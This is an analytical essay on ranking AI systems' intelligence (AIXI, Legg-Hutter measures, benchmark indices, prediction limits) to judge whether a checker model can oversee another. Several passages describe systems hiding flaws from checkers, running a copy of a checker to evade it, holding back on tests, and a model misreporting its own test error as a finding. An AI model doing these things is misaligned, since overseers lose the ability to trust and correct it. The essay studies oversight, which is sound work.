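Hutter had earlier defined an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score by construction. AIXI considers every environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but it seemed to show what perfect general intelligence would be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI's standing depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter scale scores to between 0 and 1 and discount later rewards, so that those far enough in the future hardly count.

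Their results rely on a fact about the weights, which also serve as AIXI's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. If we move almost all of the weight in any valid prior onto one computable environment and leave a little for the others in their old proportions, the result is still a valid prior, because every environment keeps some weight.

Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* is built around a policy, which is a complete rule for acting. Any policy that a computer could follow will work, such as "do nothing". The prior gives about 99% of its weight to a trap and about 1% to everything else. The trap behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior would predict while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the trap gives no reward from then on.

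An AIXI with this prior can expect less than 0.01 from departing from the policy, since it gets nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't. It therefore keeps to the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if something else would earn far more. It also never discovers its mistake, because an agent that follows the policy observes the same things whether or not the trap is real. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, so AIXI does worse than it would by tossing a coin.

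That makes it possible to build an AIXI with almost the lowest possible score. Some computable policy scores very close to the minimum, because a computer can store a table of the worst actions for as many steps as matter to the score. An AIXI whose dogma is that policy will follow it for those steps. It is therefore nearly the worst possible agent when scored with the original reference machine, even though it is optimal when scored with its own.

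A ranking can be rigged through the measure as effectively as through the agent. Suppose an environment pays nothing forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the full reward forever if it is any other. If the measure gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

The same construction can put any computable policy near the top of the ranking. On a measure that uses the dogmatic prior for "do nothing", AIXI with the same prior scores highest. That AIXI does nothing until the remaining expected reward is negligible, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

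With weights, Υ can rank any two agents, but the order may depend on the reference machine. Dropping the weights removes the need for a reference machine but makes it impossible to rank any two agents that behave differently. Without weights, one policy outranks another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is the partial order from the example of the planted bugs, with environments in place of kinds of bug. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy outranks it in this sense, and Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. If two policies ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads both of them to that situation, then gives the full reward forever for one policy's action and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither policy outranks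 the other.

### How far natural machines limit the damage

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which agent ranks higher. They argued for using only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents that cope with many kinds of environment. They also found that the order of the simple agents in their own examples wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

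This does rule out the worst cases. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller looked at how easily machines can imitate one another and sought a stable distribution over all of them, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, running the standard machine on a dogmatic one with a threshold of 0.01 takes only seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction is longer, but most of the extra length describes the standard machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Someone also still has to choose the standard machine.

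Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. For measures that allow negative rewards, Alexander and colleagues suggest a symmetry condition under which an agent that ignores its rewards should score zero. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that a class of machines with desirable properties must not allow arbitrary weights. A bad choice of machine affects prediction much less, because switching machines adds only a limited number of errors.

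The defence seems sound when one agent is better almost everywhere, since almost any reasonable weights would then give the same order. It is much weaker when each agent leads in some environments, which could easily happen with a checker and a system that were trained differently. In the three-environment example, the two machines differ by one bit for route planning and one bit for flaw-finding. Neither machine looks contrived, but they give opposite rankings.

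Some critics object to any weighting by simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes Leike and Hutter's result to suggest that complexity depends on the interpreter, and instead defines intelligence by how few examples an agent needs to generalise. The objection has some force, because preferring simple explanations is a good habit for an agent but doesn't show that success in simple environments matters more.

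### Letting the environments vote

Instead of adding up agents' rewards, Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, counts each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The method ignores the size of each win. Alexander argues that size means little because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that it multiplies all rewards by 10,000. In the three-environment example, the checker wins the vote by two to one, although it loses the equally weighted average.

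Simple majorities can fail to rank more than two agents consistently. Suppose three tests rank agents A, B and C as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two tests out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the majority gives no consistent order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) restates the theorem for AI benchmarks. With at least three models and a finite number of tests, no method of combining the tests' rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

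- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on which other models are present.
- No single test always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter sum, because the sum uses the sizes of the rewards and not only their order. The drawback is that the sum needs weights. *Beyond Arrow* instead uses a condition due to Amartya Sen to look for cases where the tests agree enough for majority rule to work. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which compares algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, cites Arrow's theorem as a reason to report a partial order.

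Alexander avoids the conflict between Arrow's conditions by using infinitely many voters. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that the conditions are then compatible, and that every method that meets them corresponds to an *ultrafilter*, a list of which sets of environments count as winning blocs. The empty set never wins, and adding members to a winning bloc leaves it winning. Of any set and its complement, exactly one wins. The overlap of two winning blocs must also win. Majority voting among three tests fails this last requirement, because tests 1 and 2 form a winning bloc, as do tests 2 and 3, but their overlap is test 2 alone, which is not a majority.

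Alexander calls one agent more intelligent than another if the environments where the first earns more reward than the second form a winning bloc. This gives a total order. If A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another, then A beats C at least where the two blocs overlap. That overlap is also a winning bloc, so cycles can't occur.

Nobody can use this definition in practice. If there are finitely many environments, every ultrafilter has a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. Ultrafilters without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many environments, but logicians have proved that it is impossible to exhibit one. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence.

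Alexander also proves that no single environment without randomness can serve as a good measure. In such an environment, an agent that ignores everything it observes can match any other agent's score by replaying a fixed list of that agent's actions. This is compatible with the later result about lotteries. In a lottery over many environments, a fixed list generally won't do as well, because the right action depends on which environment the agent is in.

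### Later measures

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure of *goal-directed intelligence* that blocks the dogmatic prior by counting its complexity against the agent. The measure asks whether some goal and some prior would make sense of the agent's behaviour. An agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if, for some choice of the two, every policy that achieves the goal at least as well has a complexity of at least

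complexity of the goal + distance of the prior from a standard simplicity prior + *g*.

One version counts running time and memory as well as program length. The rules of chess are short, but a program that plays well without an enormous search has to contain much more than the rules, so a strong player can have a high *g*. Following a dogma doesn't raise an agent's *g*, because writing the dogma into the prior or the goal takes about as much complexity as writing out the policy. Changing the reference machine changes *g* by at most a constant.

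This removes much of the arbitrariness, but the measure is still not a good guide to oversight, because each agent's *g* can refer to a different goal. A checker might outrank a system because it pursues some other goal very cleverly, and its *g* would not measure whether it can spot the system's mistakes.

The goal is another arbitrary input to Legg and Hutter's formula, because someone outside the agent has to specify the rewards. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) proposes a standard reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions of intelligence, finds none that researchers widely agree on, and recommends combining the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions. A checker that only estimates risks needs the first ability much more than the second, so a combined score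 could underrate it.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, doubt that a single scale is possible. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools and the other agents around it, because performance generally doesn't carry over to a new context. OpenAI's code reviewer fits this view, since the same model reviewed better once it could search the whole codebase. Barack and Jaegle go further, claiming that agents' intelligences are incommensurable. That seems too strong for oversight, where people can give two agents the same task in the same context and compare the results.

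### A high average and a weak spot

When the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the checker in the three-environment example outranks the system even though it scores half as high at finding hidden flaws. If the checker's job is to find flaws that the system has hidden, its skill at route planning raises its rank without improving safety.

The full formula makes this worse. Alexander notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. An environment that needs 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The environment that matters to a checker contains the system's outputs, and for a large neural network, the shortest program that reproduces them would almost certainly be far longer than 1,000 bits. On any ordinary reference machine, a checker could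 therefore miss every dangerous output and lose almost none of its score. One could choose a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight, but anyone who already knows which environment matters could test the checker there instead.

Under Alexander's vote, the critical environment may have no effect on the ranking. When no single environment is a dictator, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc, so changing the results in any finite number of them never changes the ranking. If the list includes the critical environment only once, the checker can fail there completely and still rank as more intelligent than the system it oversees.

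## Ranking two systems from their test scores

Nobody can test an AI in every environment, so rankings of real systems have to rely on the tests people have run. Most of these are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and a model that scores 95% on one may score 10% on another. A capability index combines each model's scores into one number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

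### From benchmark results to one number

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its index value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes that point.

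Suppose model X scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, while model Y has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts Y about 8.5 points above X and predicts that Y would score about 90% on the easy benchmark. This prediction assumes that whatever made Y better on the hard benchmark would also help it on the easy one.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. Benchmarks with steep slopes and little scatter influence the index most, although nobody sets their weights by hand. These are the benchmarks whose results agree closely with the others. A test of an unusual skill, such as spotting flaws that another AI has hidden, would probably agree less closely and so count for less. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since adding five maths benchmarks would make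 the whole scale reflect maths ability more.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. How much a point adds to a test score depends on the test. Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 to both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

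| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A five-point lead could therefore mean scoring 10 percentage points higher on one test and 24 points higher on another. On a test that is far too easy or far too hard for both models, their scores would be almost the same.

Each index value comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the model's true position if the formula is right. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their positions by definition. One model can be very likely to be ahead of another even when their intervals overlap. For example, if two models are five points apart and each interval extends three points either way, the intervals overlap, but the higher model has about a 97% probability of being ahead, assuming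 independent errors. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index's switch to a Bayesian model in November 2026 made such direct comparisons possible.

A single benchmark gives a much rougher answer. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, treats each benchmark as an instrument whose precision depends on its slope, its difficulty and how far real scores scatter around the predicted ones. If scores near 50% typically differ from predictions by 10 percentage points, a rough calculation with Epoch AI's formula puts the error in a model's estimated capability at about two index points either way for one ARC-AGI score in that range, and about five for one WeirdML score. For a model that scores 99% on ARC-AGI, the error grows to nearly ten points.

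These intervals cover only estimation errors within the formula, not the possibility that capability has more than one dimension. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that a single number describes a model well. Another main purpose of the index, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations in progress. Over several years the gaps between models are large, so a little vagueness about what the scale measures does less harm than in a close comparison.

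### Two models with the same index value

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, 17 points below Fable.

Epoch AI had introduced the test a month earlier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's researchers collected tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. People graded the results against a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell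 and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round covered six models and 11 tasks. Hong's November round again covered six models, and none met the employee standard on any task.

A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 65% of its tasks. Hong and colleagues point out that a person who submitted any of those outputs would have been asked to revise it, and that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that made the same mistake could mark a system down for a fault in the test.

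The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks. If November's round was about as large as October's, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 6 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and luck would be a serious possibility.

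If the gap is real, the most likely cause is that the tasks require something benchmarks seldom grade. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers tend to choose work that is easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks. In October the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. None of this explains why Astra should lose more than Fable. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which may explain the difference. That is one writer's impression, though it fits the pattern of scores.

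Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that neither model's index value reflects. A checker with this bias would tend to approve work like its own. This would be a particular risk where the checker and the system it oversees are the same model, as with OpenAI's code reviewer.

Other tests of the same two models don't give a consistent order either. OpenAI reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's result covered all 122 tasks but Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. Full marks on those nine would erase Astra's lead only if Fable averaged below about 25% on the rest. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid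 Robot Benchmark* reports that Astra also won by 71.0 to 57.5 on a test in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot.

Astra ranks first overall on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call Astra bad at software engineering, one of the 11 fields covered. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, so they included chip design and quantitative trading and left out government and real estate. Someone looking for a code reviewer would have chosen different fields and might have ranked another model first.

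### How much one general factor explains

A single number would still be a good summary if models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others. Psychologists have found this pattern in human test scores for over a century, and they call the shared part of the variation the general factor. Researchers often look for it in AI using principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on.

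Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to standard benchmark results for a large group of openly available language models. The first component explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Nearly every benchmark contributed to the first component, so the researchers interpreted it as general capability. The second component mostly reflected reasoning in mathematics and code.

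Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *metabench*, using results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks. They found a single common factor that had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' total scores.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) did the same kind of analysis for Epoch AI with more recent models. The main component was again close to general capability. Burnham named the next one "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, where an AI uses tools over many steps, but weaker at vision and mathematics than their general capability would suggest. A checker that reads code and a checker that inspects images could therefore need opposite scores on this component.

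It is less clear why there is a general factor at all. One skill may carry over to many tasks, or developers may be working on every popular benchmark at once. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. If skill carries over, a high index value is some evidence that a model would also be good at a job nobody has tested, such as detecting concealed sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence if developers train for each benchmark.

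The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on which models are in the sample, even when the tests stay the same. Suppose two tests each measure general capability plus a skill of their own, and the two special skills are unrelated and equally variable. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available, general capability might vary three times as much as each special skill (in standard deviations). The tests would then have a correlation of 0.9, and the first component would explain 95% of the variance. In a sample of only leading models, general capability might vary half as much as each special skill. The correlation would then be 0.2, and the first component would explain 60% of the variance, compared with 50% for two completely unrelated tests.

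A general factor can therefore explain 80% or more of the variance across all models even if two of the top models differ greatly. Oversight will often involve two top models, since a company that wants a strong checker for its best model will probably choose another of the best.

Adding dimensions to the index removes some of this difficulty. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* refits Epoch AI's index with four abilities per test-taker and adds human results. It uses more than one ability because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value suits both. However, four numbers give only a partial order until someone chooses weights for them.

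### The dispute over a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly thought that people who warned of superintelligence pictured intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with insects at the low end, humans higher up and machines about to exceed the top.

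Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) replied with *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that claims to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it might refer to height, weight, volume or some combination of them. Size is ambiguous in this way, but container ships are still larger than people.

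The parody is a good answer to Kelly's claim that such comparisons are meaningless, because a ship is larger than a person whether we measure height, weight or volume. It is less helpful in close cases. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but usually lighter, so neither is simply larger. Similarly, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 seems simply smarter than the other. An AI that beat every human expert at every intellectual task would be more like the ship, and Kelly's argument gives no reason to think such an AI is impossible.

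The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had already found a way round the problem in *The Singularity*. The paper examines the argument that AI systems will design better AI systems, which will design better ones still, until they far surpass us. Stated in terms of "intelligence", the argument seems to need a scale of intelligence. Chalmers restates it without one:

- There is some capacity G for which an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
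- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- Some other capacity H, which people care about, rises when G rises far enough.

G could be skill at programming AI and H could be skill at science. Neither needs to be intelligence as a whole, and it doesn't matter how G compares with a squirrel's memory.

The same approach applies to oversight. Let H be the ability to detect dangerous outputs and G be whatever an index measures. The claim that a checker is safe because it scores higher on the index then relies on something like the third premise, that H increases with G. That premise is testable, and it is least secure when the difference in G is small. Chalmers needed only that *large enough* increases in G would raise H, and a difference of a couple of index points doesn't meet that condition.

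The dispute resumed in December 2025 over the word "general". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, said that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people think of themselves as general because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

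LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, then made an argument about efficiency. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible ways to sort what the eye sees into "yes" and "no". A brain whose wiring takes N bits to describe can carry out at most 2^N of these sortings. Even if N were 10¹⁶, that would be a vanishingly small fraction of them.

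LeCun's arithmetic is sound, but it counts every possible sorting equally, and nearly all of them are random noise that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's definition can't be used to rank systems if it counts a system as general because it could learn anything given unlimited time and memory, since a great many systems would qualify. A checker has to find the flaw before the system's action takes effect, so the relevant measure is performance within limits, as LeCun said.

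LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that human abilities are a poor standard of generality because humans aren't general. They would aim instead for AI that can *learn* to outdo people at anything important that people do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. That standard would favour a checker that adapts quickly to a new kind of system over one with a better record on old ones. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

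In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines artificial general intelligence as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. After trying Fable 5.2 on a range of hard assignments, Mollick judged that it almost met this definition but was "jagged", still falling well behind people in important areas. Because the definition covers only most tasks, a model could meet it and still be bad at the one task a checker has to do.

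### Why a score is only a lower bound

A test result shows how a model performed with particular instructions, tools and effort, and it might have done better with a different setup. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, the robotics group Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. If the software had made no difference, a gap this large in the success rates would occur only about 3% of the time.

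Effort settings can also change a ranking. Zvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, only at its maximum setting, and that the leading models are tied at 62 at the lower "xhigh" setting. A model may also score below its ability because of its training or because it has some reason to hold back.

These effects don't cancel out when someone compares a checker with a system. Underestimating the checker is harmless, since the real checker can only be better, but underestimating the system is dangerous because the system may be ahead without the evaluator knowing. To show that the checker is ahead, an evaluator needs a lower bound on the checker's ability and an upper bound on the system's, and ordinary testing supplies only the lower bound. The closest substitute for the upper bound is the score the system reaches after evaluators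 try hard to raise it, with better tools, more attempts and extra training on the task, until further work stops helping.

Scores can also be too high. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may do better on them than on fresh ones, so its score is a lower bound for that benchmark but not for the underlying skill. Generous marking has the same effect. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. The judges accepted 8.3% of the projects completed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% of those completed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

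The researchers also tried an AI judge. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it ranked the models correctly but gave Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its real score and GPT-5.5 almost three times. That implies the judge's scores were roughly 21% and a little under 19%, which would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to trust either model with a job.

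The reason for the error matters more for oversight than its size. To judge these projects fairly, a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which is what current agents do worst. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture while its 3D model remained flawed. A judge had to open the model and inspect the geometry to catch this. The AI judge was weak at the same task as the AI workers, and a general index would not have revealed this shared weakness.

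### What an evaluator should report

A model with a higher general index score can still score lower on a particular kind of work, as two models from autumn 2026 show. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that picked GPT-6 Astra to review Fable 5.1's code because it was "smarter" would have chosen the model with the lower score for that work. Scores can also change when the model doesn't, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 on the general index, two points above Lee's figure.

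Before claiming that a checker outranks a system on tests, an evaluator should therefore report:

- the index or benchmark, its date, and the exact versions of both models;
- the difference between the two scores with its own margin of error, since two separate intervals can mislead;
- the instructions, tools, effort and number of attempts each side had, and what the evaluator did to raise the system's score;
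- the results for the tests closest to the checker's job, even if they reverse the overall order;
- how many tasks those results cover, and any that one side skipped;
- who or what marked the answers, and how often that marking agreed with careful human marking;
- whether either model could have trained on the questions.

The tests closest to the checker's job matter most, but for many checkers they won't exist yet. Most benchmarks measure how well a model produces answers, while a checker has to judge another system's answers. An evaluator can build a suitable test by planting known flaws in the system's outputs, as in the earlier example of the planted bugs, and should also count the checker's false alarms. An evaluator who has only a general index can report that the checker scores higher on it, but should add that the checker's ability to catch the system's mistakes hasn't been measured.

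## Ranking two systems by accuracy of prediction

Ranking systems by accuracy of prediction avoids one of the choices that make general problem-solving hard to score. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure requires someone to decide what earns a reward in each environment. A forecast can be scored without choosing a goal, by checking whether it came true. Predictive accuracy would also suit a guardrail like the proposed Scientist AI, which would only estimate probabilities.

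The choice of reference machine matters less too. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method for predicting a sequence of bits. It gives a weight to every program that could have output the bits so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It then predicts the next bit that has more total weight. Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence is 1,000 bits long. That program has a weight of 2^(−1000) and keeps it, because it never gets a bit wrong. Each mistake the method makes removes at least half of the remaining weight, because every program that predicted the wrong bit is dropped. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so a 1,001st mistake would leave less than the true program's own weight. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

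Switching to another reference machine raises this limit only slightly. The 20-bit translator that could change a weight in universal intelligence by a factor of about a million would allow at most 20 more mistakes here. The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so a checker could make all of them in its first week.

No computer can run Solomonoff's method. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) quotes Solomonoff's view that any method a computer can run will make "catastrophically poor" predictions for a large space of regularities.

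### The sequence that beats a given predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether any program a computer can run comes close to Solomonoff's ideal. He defined a predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and always produces a guess at the next one. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it *learns* a sequence if its mistakes eventually stop.

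Every predictor has a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess given the earlier bits. The sequence is no more complex than the predictor, up to a constant, because a program can generate it using the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess.

For example, suppose a predictor called Repeat first guesses 0, then always guesses that the next bit will match the last one. If every bit turns out to be the opposite of Repeat's guess, the sequence is 101010 and so on. A second predictor, Flip, always guesses the opposite of Repeat.

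| Predictor | Correct on 101010 | Correct on 111111 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Flip | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Repeat gets every bit of the first pattern wrong and makes only one mistake on the second, however long the patterns continue. Over the same bits, Flip gets all of the first pattern right but only the opening bit of the second. If one predictor outranks another only when it learns everything the other learns and more, neither outranks the other.

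Randomizing the predictor's guesses doesn't remove the problem. A program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 for each bit and write down the less likely value, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg uses this construction to show that a powerful predictor must be complex. If a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, the sequence that beats it must have a complexity above *n*. That sequence is no more complex than the predictor, up to a constant, so the predictor's own complexity must be about *n* bits or more. A checker that could learn the behaviour of every system describable in a trillion bits would itself need about a trillion bits, regardless of its design or running time.

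The requirement is much weaker for predicting a single system. Every computable sequence has a predictor hardly more complex than the sequence, which counts the bits so far, runs the program that generates the sequence, and reads off the next bit. The predictor can also be far simpler than the sequence. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, although it will get about half of the first million wrong.

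A panel of small predictors cannot always replace one large predictor, even if the panel follows whichever member has made the fewest mistakes so far. Legg imagines a panel of every predictor shorter than *n* bits and constructs a sequence on which, at every step, the member with the best record is wrong. Every member therefore keeps making mistakes forever. The sequence has a complexity of only slightly more than *n* bits.

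These hard sequences take an extraordinarily long time to compute, which limits what they mean for real systems. If some program can write the *n*th bit of a sequence in fewer than 2^*n* steps, from some point on, then one short, fixed predictor learns that sequence. After *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. It would learn the output of any system that people could run, but after only 100 bits it might need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. For practical systems, then, the checker's computing time is a tighter limit than its complexity. The original difficulty also returns once the predictor has a time limit, because reversing its guesses adds almost nothing to its complexity, even when complexity includes running time. Legg points out that the results hold for any measure of complexity with this property, including measures that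 count time or memory.

When *n* is above some threshold, a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which the earlier result rules out. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. An evaluator therefore can't expect a proof that a checker predicts every sequence up to a high level of complexity, even if the checker does.

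### Predicting a system that reacts

A sequence in Legg's paper is fixed before the predictor starts, but an AI system may be able to respond to its checker. Suppose a checker predicts which of two files a system will hide a flaw in, and an engineer has time to read only the predicted file. If the system can run a copy of the checker first, it can put the flaw in the other file.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven imagines a person whose main aim is to do something other than what a predictor expects. Later writers call this person the avoider. The avoider has all the information the predictor has, and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the avoider would choose option A, the avoider would realise this and choose B. The information must therefore either be partly false or imply no prediction.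 Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider can reconstruct it.

Scriven was writing about the limits of psychology, but noted that a computer could play the avoider, since the motive is easy to program. The paper also answers the objection that a third party could predict both sides. The avoider may want to prove the third party wrong as well, but the number of predictors it can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options. With two files, two checkers that name different files can't both be wrong. But the engineer still has to solve the original prediction problem to decide which checker to believe.

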